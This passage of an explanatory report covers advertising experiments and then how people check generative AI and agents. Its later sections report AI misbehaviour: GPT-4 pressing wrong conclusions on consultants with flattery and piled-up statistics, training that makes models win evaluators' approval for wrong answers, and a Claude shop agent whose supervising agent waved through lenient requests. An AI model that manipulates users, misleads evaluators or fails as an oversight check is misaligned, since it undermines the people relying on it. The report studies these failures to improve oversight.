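Here that is 500 ± 190, or about 310 to 690. The next table compares this with a test that has the same purchase rates and spending per person but only 50,000 people in each group.

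| People in each group | Cost | Purchases with advertising | Purchases without | Incremental sales | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 310 to 690 |
| 50,000 | $2,500 | 250 | 225 | 25 | −18 to 68 |

The smaller test can't distinguish the advertising's effect from zero, but it can't show that the advertising failed either. The advertising may have produced 68 additional sales for $2,500, which would be only $37 each. Canceling the campaign because the result is "not significant" would be as poor a use of the evidence as expanding it because 25 is more than zero.

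A wide interval may still be enough for a decision. If the retailer earns $70 on each sale before advertising costs, the platform's report implies a profit of $20,000. But at 500 incremental sales, the retailer would lose $15,000, and even at 690 it would lose money. If it earns $120 on each sale, it probably makes a profit of $10,000, but at 310 sales it would lose about $13,000. In that case, it might reasonably continue the campaign and run another test.

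The retailer could run the test while showing the campaign to nine in ten people instead of half. If it held out 200,000 of the two million people, the estimate would still be 500 incremental sales per million people reached, but it would be less precise, with an interval of about 190 to 810.

The company should count everyone assigned to the advertising group, even people who never see an advertisement, perhaps because they don't open the app that week. The holdout group contains the same kind of people, so leaving them out of only the advertising group brings back the selection problem that randomisation removed. The company should also decide in advance how long to run the test. If it checks every day and stops when the result looks good, that result will often be due to chance.

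When the platform assigns customers to groups at random, it may also count the sales, since the retailer doesn't know which customers were in which group. A test by region avoids this. Like eBay, the retailer can stop advertising in randomly chosen areas and use its own order records to compare sales there with sales elsewhere. But a country has far fewer regions than people, and sales in a region can change for many other reasons.

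A holdout test also measures the average effect of the whole budget, whereas a manager usually has to decide whether to spend a bit more or less. If the retailer could get 400 incremental sales for $25,000, the second $25,000 would buy only 100 more, at $250 each. The retailer could detect this by showing a half-sized campaign to a third group, but it would need many more people to measure the difference.

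### Why clear answers are expensive

Most advertisers can't run a test with two million people, and some that can will still get an imprecise estimate. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of people. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. For example, a campaign with an estimated return of 20% could have an interval from −35% to 75%.

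A World Bank blog post on the working paper reports that only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect. Only three could distinguish a campaign that broke even from one with a return of 50%.

The working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) explains why an advertisement's effect on sales is hard to measure. An advertisement costs so little per person that a tiny increase in average spending can pay for it, but individual spending varies so much that such an increase is hard to detect. Most people buy nothing in a given week, and a few buy a lot. In the paper's data, the standard deviation of a person's spending was commonly ten times the average.

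An invented case with the same variability shows the difficulty. Customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The retailer keeps half of its revenue as profit before advertising, and the campaign costs 20 cents per person. It breaks even if it raises average spending by 40 cents. The sample must be large enough to bring the margin of error down to the difference that matters:

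| What the retailer wants to distinguish | Difference in average spending | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking even from having no effect | $0.40 | 480,000 |
| A return of 50% from breaking even | $0.20 | 1.9 million |
| A return of 10% from breaking even | $0.04 | 48 million |

A test needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large, so a company can often run a test big enough to tell whether its advertising has any effect on sales, but not whether it is slightly profitable. Counting purchases instead of dollars reduces the variation, as in the holdout example, but misses any effect on how much people spend.

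A smaller company can combine the results of several tests. If the effect stays about the same, twenty tests with 50,000 people in each group are together as precise as one test with a million in each. The company can also test larger changes, such as stopping a type of advertising completely. Until it has enough data, it should treat its return on advertising as unknown. The advertising platform's figure will look more precise because it is a count of the sales credited to advertisements, with no estimate of how many would have happened without them.

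### When the two halves of a test see different people

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which are meant to show which of two advertisements works better. In *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025), Braun and Schwartz explain that the two advertisements often reach different kinds of people, although the name "A/B test" suggests that similar people see both. They call this divergent delivery. The platform randomly decides which advertisement each user may see, but its targeting software then chooses, separately for each advertisement, which of those users actually see it. If the software predicts that the advertisements will appeal to different kinds of people, it shows them to different kinds of people.

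In a hypothetical test, the garden-tools retailer compares an advertisement that lists a mower's specifications with one that shows a tidy lawn. The lawn advertisement works better both on keen gardeners and on everyone else. But the software shows the specifications mostly to keen gardeners, who are much more likely to buy a mower.

| | Specifications | Tidy lawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase rate among keen gardeners | 2.0% | 2.2% |
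| Purchase rate among other people | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Share of viewers who are keen gardeners | 80% | 20% |
| Purchase rate reported by the test | 1.70% | 0.92% |

The advertisement with the specifications appears nearly twice as effective, but if equal numbers of both kinds of people had seen each advertisement, the one with the tidy lawn would have done better, at 1.40% to 1.25%. A larger test would not help, because the difference comes from who saw each advertisement, not from chance.

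The result can still be useful for choosing what to run on that platform, since the same software will deliver the advertisements afterwards. However, purchase rates alone don't show which advertisement adds more sales, because keen gardeners might have bought a mower anyway. The result also doesn't show that customers prefer specifications, so the retailer would be wrong to put them on its packaging, in its emails or in a shop window on that basis, because no software chooses who sees them there.

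A platform's test may also measure something narrower than the advertiser wants to know. Google offers a one-click experiment that splits a search campaign in half and adds AI Max to one side (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads 1-Click AI Max Experiment*). This helps an advertiser decide whether to turn AI Max on, but both halves include advertising, so the test can't show whether the campaign as a whole is worth its cost. Even the comparison between the halves can mislead if it uses credited sales, because the AI Max half could get credit for customers who would otherwise have come through a free link.

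### Two reporting errors at Facebook

Platforms' reports can also be wrong by their own definitions. In September 2016, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had overstated the average time people spent watching videos for about two years. Facebook had added up the time from everyone who started a video but divided it by only the number who watched for at least three seconds.

For instance, if 1,000 people start a video, 600 of them watch for at least three seconds, and viewing time totals 6,000 seconds, the average is 6 seconds. Facebook's method would have given 10 seconds. The advertising group Publicis told its clients that Facebook had said the figures were probably 60% to 80% too high.

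Facebook apologised, corrected the figure and told advertisers that the error had not affected what they paid. That was true only in that Facebook didn't bill them by average viewing time. Advertisers, agencies and publishers used the figure to decide how much to invest in video and to compare Facebook with its competitors. Some advertisers sued, alleging that the overstatement was much larger and that Facebook had known about it for more than a year before telling them. Facebook denied the claims but settled for $40 million in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing.

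The other error affected conversion lift, Facebook's own holdout test, which advertisers would have used to check Facebook's reports. The test withholds a campaign from a random group and estimates how many purchases the campaign added. In November 2020, the trade press reported that a coding error had distorted the results of some of these tests for about a year, affecting several thousand advertisers. Facebook said it had found the problem while improving its measurement products and had fixed it. It offered credits to advertisers whose results had changed substantially.

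Errors in lift tests are hard to notice because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. In the holdout example, if the platform counted 5,100 purchases in the advertising group instead of 5,000, that count would be 2% too high, but the incremental effect would rise from 500 to 600, an error of 20%. The advertiser would have no reason to suspect an error, since 600 is well inside the interval it expected.

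Neither case is good evidence of automation bias among advertisers. They couldn't see the records behind Facebook's figures, so most of them had no information that contradicted those figures. A company that also ran tests by region would have had an independent estimate, at least of the effect on sales. I think a large advertiser should run these tests occasionally even if it trusts the platform, because a platform can make honest mistakes in its code.

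### The case for letting the platform decide

None of this shows that marketers should take back control of bids and audiences. A person can't set a price for each of millions of auctions. A platform also has data from everyone who advertises on it, while each advertiser sees only its own customers. That advantage grew after April 2021, when Apple restricted tracking of iPhone users and Meta lost much of the data connecting individual advertisements with purchases. Meta now fills the gaps with statistical models that, as Rijo points out, need more data than any single advertiser has.

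Some evidence suggests that automated campaigns produce better results. When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported that they cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 A/B tests against advertisers' usual campaigns. It also said that campaigns performed 22% better without the detailed exclusions that marketers used to add by hand. Google reports that non-retail advertisers get 7% more conversions or conversion value, at a similar cost or return, with the full set of AI Max features than with its search matching alone.

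All of these figures come from the companies that sell the advertising, and they appear to count credited purchases, so a campaign could score well by finding more people who were about to buy. Smarter Ecommerce's figures for AI Max are more mixed. Across more than 250 campaigns, AI Max added a median of 13% to conversion value, but those conversions cost a median of 16% more than usual. The median change in sales value per dollar spent was zero, and individual campaigns ranged from 42% better to 35% worse (Search Engine Journal). The analysis had no randomised comparison, so it doesn't establish whether AI Max caused additional sales either.

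Averages are also a poor guide for any one advertiser. In June 2026, Meta cited a return of $4.13 for each dollar of advertising, averaged over more than a million campaigns. PPC Land (2026) notes that some of these campaigns returned far more and others far less. If the figure measures revenue, as such figures usually do, a retailer that keeps 20% of its revenue would get back 83 cents for each dollar spent on ads. Meta also credits its business assistant with a 12% lower cost per result for small businesses (EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*), but businesses that follow an assistant's advice may differ in other ways from those that don't.

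Marketers' own judgement has some problems that automation doesn't. Someone who adjusts a campaign every Monday according to last week's sales is mostly responding to chance, because a week's sales involve too few people to measure an effect. Marketers who exclude an audience because it seems unlikely to buy rarely find out whether they were right. Manual campaigns can also make the same central error as automated ones, since a marketer who relies on credited sales will spend heavily on advertising to people who were about to buy anyway.

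It therefore makes sense to let the platform choose the bids and most of the audience, while the company uses its own tests to decide how much to spend in total and what counts as success. The company can also use the tests to improve the goal it gives the software. Google, for example, lets advertisers assign different values to different conversions. In the earlier example, only about 4% of the sales to recent visitors were incremental, compared with 60% of the sales to new people. If each sale earns $100, the retailer could value a sale to a recent visitor at about $4 and a sale to a new person at $60. This would steer the software toward people whom the advertising might persuade.

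### How marketers use the tools

Media buyers interviewed in Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) seem to view automation critically. One agency puts 60% to 70% of its Meta spending through Advantage+ but complains that the software spends too much on low-quality placements. The founder of another agency has seen better performance from some of the tools but treats Meta's figures as a sign of direction rather than exact measurements. Big brands have mostly refused to let Meta's AI alter their ads.

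They still use many of the tools, though not always by choice. Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, described constantly searching the settings for new features that Meta had turned on without telling her team. A marketer who leaves such a feature on may therefore not have agreed to it. Owen also felt pressure to accept some low-risk suggestions in case refusing them hurt her campaigns' performance. Meta denies that it penalises advertisers who opt out and says that since March 2026 it has saved their choice to opt out of its creative features for future campaigns. Even if Meta does not penalise them, advertisers may accept its suggestions because they believe it does.

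These are a few people whom a journalist chose to interview. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2019) provides broader evidence from five years of bidding data. It covers advertisers who, like eBay, were buying advertisements on searches for their own names when no competitor was doing so. Only about 11% of them stopped after the press widely reported eBay's results. Some of the others may have had good reasons to continue, since a less famous company might gain more from such advertisements. But any of them could have checked by turning the advertisements off for a few weeks in randomly chosen places.

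This doesn't show that they deferred to an automated system. Habit would explain it equally well, and so would a marketing department's wish to protect its budget, or an agency's wish to protect a fee that depends on how much the client spends. Almost no advertising research measures automation bias directly. The experiments at eBay and Facebook measured how advertising affected customers, and comparisons of automated with manual campaigns measure how well the software performs. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give marketers a platform's report and a holdout result that contradicts it, then see which one they use to set next month's budget. They would also need a second group that received only the holdout result, to find out how much of the error came from the report.

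## Checking the work of generative AI and agents

Researchers do not seem to have given marketers a platform's report together with evidence that contradicts it, but they have done something similar with management consultants and generative AI (software that produces text or images on request).

A pricing system that proposes £59 gives an analyst a number to accept or reject. A language model will also write several paragraphs about competitors, margins and the time of year. This can make checking easier, because the analyst can look up each factual claim. But a model can produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong price. Most people have learned that when a colleague writes a clear, detailed memo, the colleague has usually done the work, and they mistakenly assume the same of a model's memo. The analyst can also ask the model to check its own answer, which feels like a second opinion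 although it comes from the same source.

### Where GPT-4 helped consultants and where it misled them

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The paper was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

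Each consultant did one of two assignments. In the first, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered 18 questions about it, including some that asked them to divide customers into segments and write a press release. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that GPT-4 could handle these questions. In the second, 373 consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but their notes of interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and files.

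| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe: quality of answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: clarity and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe assignment, GPT-4 made the consultants better and faster, and those who had done worst on a preliminary task gained most. On the brand assignment, it made them about 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract gives this as 19%, but relative to the 84.5% of the group without AI, the fall is about 23%.)

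The wrong recommendations fit the definition of a commission error. The interview notes contradicted GPT-4's conclusion, and more than four in five consultants without AI got the right answer from the same files. The results don't show whether the consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 skipped the notes or read them and then let its answer change their minds. Prompt training did not reduce these errors and may have increased them, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

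Graders who didn't know the right answer scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Without AI, right recommendations averaged about 6.0 and wrong ones about 5.3. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong recommendations by roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, to about 7. A partner who judged by the quality of the argument would have ranked many wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 above right ones written without it. She could have caught the errors only by checking the interview notes.

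A single assignment, designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, can't show how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work. But the two assignments were about equally complex for a person, so the consultants had no easy way to tell which one GPT-4 could do.

### Arguing with the model

Some consultants did question GPT-4 on the brand assignment. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article from MIT's business school, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate its output. When they asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its original choice. When they pressed harder, its replies added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of calculations, claims to credibility and references to what "we" had found.

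*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample as 244. That figure and the figure of 72 are probably both right. In the experiment, 119 consultants had GPT-4 for the brand assignment and another 125 had GPT-4 with prompt training, for a total of 244. The 72 were probably the ones among them who challenged GPT-4. If so, about seven in ten never did. Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, which would be about 18 each for 244 people, a more plausible number than 60 each for 72.

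The study doesn't show how much the persuasion mattered, because no group received neutral replies to the same challenges. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case had a correct answer. That doubt is less convincing because 84.5% of unaided consultants agreed on an answer. His stronger objection is that a person told to validate an answer will usually defend it, and a language model imitates what people do.

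Other tests found that models give in too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), language models switched to the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time on average when given a fully argued rebuttal, and 84.5% of the time when given one casual style of rebuttal. These models may have behaved so differently from GPT-4 because the rebuttals offered a different answer, whereas the consultants often asked GPT-4 to justify its own. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, FlipFlop, in which models became less accurate when challenged.

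An invented example shows why asking a model "are you sure?" is a weak test. A model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. When challenged, it withdraws 40% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of the 420 answers it withdraws, 360 (86%) were right. Of the 580 it keeps, 93% are right, compared with 90% before the challenge. The reviewer has learned very little, and if she discards every withdrawn answer, she loses six right answers for each wrong one.

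Moving the question to a new conversation may not stop a model from switching to a challenger's answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, GPT-4.1 switched in 36.2% of cases when a user challenged it in conversation, and in 26.5% when it judged the two answers side by side. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge (46.1%) than in conversation (37.6%).

The study of the consultants recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI "judges" to criticise the output. Checking outside the chat is safer, because a judge that reads the same spreadsheet and overlooks the same interview will agree with the first model without confirming anything. A judge is more useful when it has a narrow task and its own evidence, for example when it opens every cited web page to see whether the quoted sentence is there.

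### Three hundred forecasts of one share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Each saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and everyone made a second forecast.

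Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts had proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's had proved more accurate.

The difference in how people revised their forecasts is the more reliable result, because they were randomly assigned to the two groups and the groups started with similar expectations. The result on accuracy is much weaker, because the experiment had many forecasters but they all forecast the same stock, which left hardly any outcomes to judge them by. Whether optimism looked like a mistake depended on what Nvidia's price did next. If the price had jumped, the ChatGPT group would have looked more accurate. No peer-reviewed version of the study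 seems to have appeared.

The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT made people overconfident, because more of them gave forecasts with decimals. But someone who copies a figure such as $131.40 from a chat window will give a forecast with decimals without feeling any surer of it. Asking participants for a range as well as a single price would have measured confidence better.

The optimism may come partly from the models themselves. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in share prices, although individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. The version of ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, and Nvidia's price had been rising, so a forecast that extended the trend would have raised the managers'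 own forecasts.

According to notes on a talk by Green, published by Princeton (2026), the researchers told the model to reason step by step, use a statistical model and beware of extrapolating. Together, these instructions removed at most a third of the effect. A company that adds "avoid bias" to its standard prompt still has to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Newer models and rarer errors

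All these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how quickly such findings go out of date, lists GPT-4's successors up to GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. A current model might read the interview notes correctly, and Dell’Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model may make any given task possible for AI. Nobody seems to have repeated the consulting, persuasion or Nvidia experiments with a 2026 model. Their results are therefore better evidence of what people do when a fluent system is wrong than of how often today's systems are wrong.

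Better models make fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. One reason is that checking pays off less often, as the effort model of the recruiters predicts. Another is that the obvious errors may disappear first. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of the most obvious errors but only 31% of the conceptual ones. Suppose those rates also apply to a company's reviewers, and a new model makes far fewer errors of the obvious kind:

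| Errors per 1,000 answers | Obvious | Conceptual | Caught | Catch rate | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 60 | 40 | 62 | 62% | 38 |
| Newer model | 5 | 25 | 12 | 40% | 18 |

The reviewers now catch a smaller share of errors, but fewer errors get through, so the company is still better off. It would be worse off only if the average missed error cost more than twice as much as before. That could happen if managers responded to the improvement by using the model for larger decisions.

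Training can make a model's errors harder to spot without making them rarer. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of human evaluators, a common method in the industry. Evaluators then approved more of the models' wrong answers, although the models hadn't become any better at the tasks. The evaluators had only a few minutes per answer, so people with time to look up the facts may do better.

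### What Deloitte and Air Canada failed to check

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report on its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte had written it under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist, nor did some of the research papers the report cited, and a quotation it attributed to a Federal Court judgment was invented.

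Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and disclosed in it that the team had used GPT-4o through the department's computer system. The firm acknowledged that some references were wrong but didn't say publicly whether the AI had produced them. It repaid a little under A$100,000, the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte failed to check whether its sources existed. The original report had about 140 references, and at three minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in a day. But a reviewer also needs to check whether the sources support the claims that cite them. Rudge pointed out that the corrected version replaced some single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. This second check takes longer, so a reviewer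 could limit it to the claims that the recommendations depend on and a random sample of the rest.

Air Canada's case involved a much smaller sum. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after the journey. Air Canada refused him the reduction, and he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia.

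In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI, but the ruling would apply equally to one that did.

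Air Canada failed to compare its chatbot's answers with its own policy. A company can write 200 questions that its policy pages answer, put them to the chatbot, and repeat the test whenever the policy or the software changes. It shouldn't rely on customers to find contradictions. Moffatt could have reached the contrary evidence with one click, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. He reasonably relied on the chatbot, and the airline was responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

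### Agents that buy and sell

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, as well as giving advice. It might compare suppliers, place an order and email the customer a delivery date. If it misreads the quantity at the start, the order and the email will both be wrong, and the company may have spent the money before anyone checks.

In a test called Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people moved the goods. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to employees who asked, although nearly all of its customers were employees. For a while it told customers to pay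 into an account that did not exist.

A person could have caught the loss on the cubes by comparing sale prices with purchase invoices, and the payment error by checking the bank account. Reading Claude's messages would have helped less, because Claude usually gave a friendly reason for each discount.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claude look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Appointing a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline helped less. That agent approved requests for lenient treatment, such as refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the second was a poor independent check on the first.

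The customers in both phases were mostly Anthropic staff, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. They may have tried harder than ordinary customers would, but less hard than a dishonest supplier might.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. The buying agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product. Some models also sent all their payments to sellers that used manipulative messages, while others resisted. In another simulation that year, Allouah and colleagues found that moving a product elsewhere on the page changed how often shopping agents bought it.

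A company can test its own buying agent before giving it any money by showing it the same ten quotes in several different orders. If the agent's choice changes with the order, it is not choosing on price and quality alone. The company doesn't need to know which quote is best to run this test. Requiring at least three quotes before any purchase would also stop the agent from accepting the first offer before seeing others.

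### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before actions such as changing a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

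Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but users who no longer approve each step have more reason to interrupt later. A higher rate of interruptions also doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. The comparison is also between different people, since those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

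Having agents ask permission more often would not necessarily help. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Like the lender's 97% agreement rate, this figure could come from careful users with a good agent or from users who click without reading. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but a buyer may not learn that an agent chose the wrong supplier until the goods arrive.

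### Limits, records and samples

An agent that spends money should first have a spending limit that it cannot change. The limit belongs in the payment system, for instance on a card with a fixed balance, because customers and suppliers may be able to get an agent to ignore an instruction in its prompt. A limit per purchase isn't enough, since an agent can make many small purchases. If it can spend £1,000 a day and someone checks the account once a week, it could lose £7,000 before anyone notices. Checking every day would reduce that to £1,000 without restricting the agent further. As with Zillow's homes, the limit should cover orders the agent has placed as well as bills the company has paid.

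Human approval is most valuable just before an action that the company can't reverse. An agent can draft an email, fill a basket or reserve stock without asking, because a person can easily undo these actions. Sending a payment, signing a contract and promising a customer a refund are harder to undo. The company can often make an action reversible by delaying it, but the delay helps only if somebody checks the action before it takes effect.

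Whoever checks an agent's work should use records that the agent didn't write. An agent may report that it ordered 40 hedge trimmers at £52, but the supplier's confirmation, the bank statement and the delivery note show what it actually did. Software can match most of these documents and send only the differences to a person. Companies should test automated campaigns against their own sales records for the same reason.

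With those measures in place, people can stop approving every step. Suppose a retailer's agent takes 400 actions a day, 8 of them wrong, and a reviewer has one hour to check them. If she reviews all 400, she has nine seconds for each. If a check that short catches one error in ten, she stops about one a day. She could instead spend three minutes on each of 20 actions, checking the 15 largest that can't be undone and 5 chosen at random. If those 15 include three of the errors and a three-minute check catches 80% of errors, she stops two or three expensive errors a day.

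The five random checks will rarely catch an error, but they let her estimate how often the agent's other actions go wrong. Over 20 working days she will have checked 100 of these actions. If she finds no errors, the 95% interval for the rate of errors that her checks would catch runs from 0% to about 4%. That may be good enough for £20 orders that the retailer can return, but it is too uncertain to justify raising the agent's spending limit tenfold.

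Her sample should also include cases where the agent did nothing. If it reads the supplier's emails and overlooks one about a higher cost for lawnmowers, the mistake won't appear in its list of actions. She would have to pick a few emails at random and ask what the agent should have done about them.
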